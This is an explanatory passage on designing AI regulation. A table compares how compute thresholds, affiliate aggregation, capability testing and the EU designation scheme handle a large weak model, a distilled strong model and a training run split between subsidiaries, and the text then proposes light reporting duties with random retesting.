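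Suppose a corporate group splits a training run between two subsidiaries. One trains a model with 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, and the other adds 2 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. Because the addition is less than a third of the original compute, the one-third test does not make the second subsidiary a provider. Each subsidiary spends $600 million a year.

| Design | Large run, modest abilities | Distilled model, strong abilities | Run split between affiliates |
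|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold, each company counted alone | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Compute threshold, affiliates added together | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Compute threshold with an anti-evasion clause | Caught | Missed, unless the regulator proves purpose | Caught if the regulator proves purpose |
| Compute filter, then capability tests | Tested, then released | Missed, because nobody tests it | Tested if affiliates are added together |
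| Capability tests for every model | Not caught | Caught if the tests are good | Treated like any other model |
| EU presumption, rebuttal and designation | Caught, but the provider can rebut | Caught if the provider notifies or the Commission designates it | Caught if the Commission treats the sisters as one developer or designates the model |
| $1 billion of spending, affiliates added together | Caught | Missed | Caught |

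A good design would exempt the first model and cover the other two. Testing every model comes closest, but it is the most expensive option, and developers can still game the tests. Testing only models above a compute threshold is affordable but misses the distilled model. The EU's design can get all three right, but only if the Commission decides each case well.

The distilled model is the hardest to catch because the Commission has to find it first. A light duty starting at about 10^24 FLOP would help. Developers of models above that figure could report scores on a short set of standard tests, and the Commission could examine the models that did unusually well. If there were 200 such models and 20 did unusually well, and each examination took one person three months, the 36 staff would finish in less than two months. A developer could try to keep its scores low, so the Commission would also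 need to retest a random sample of models.
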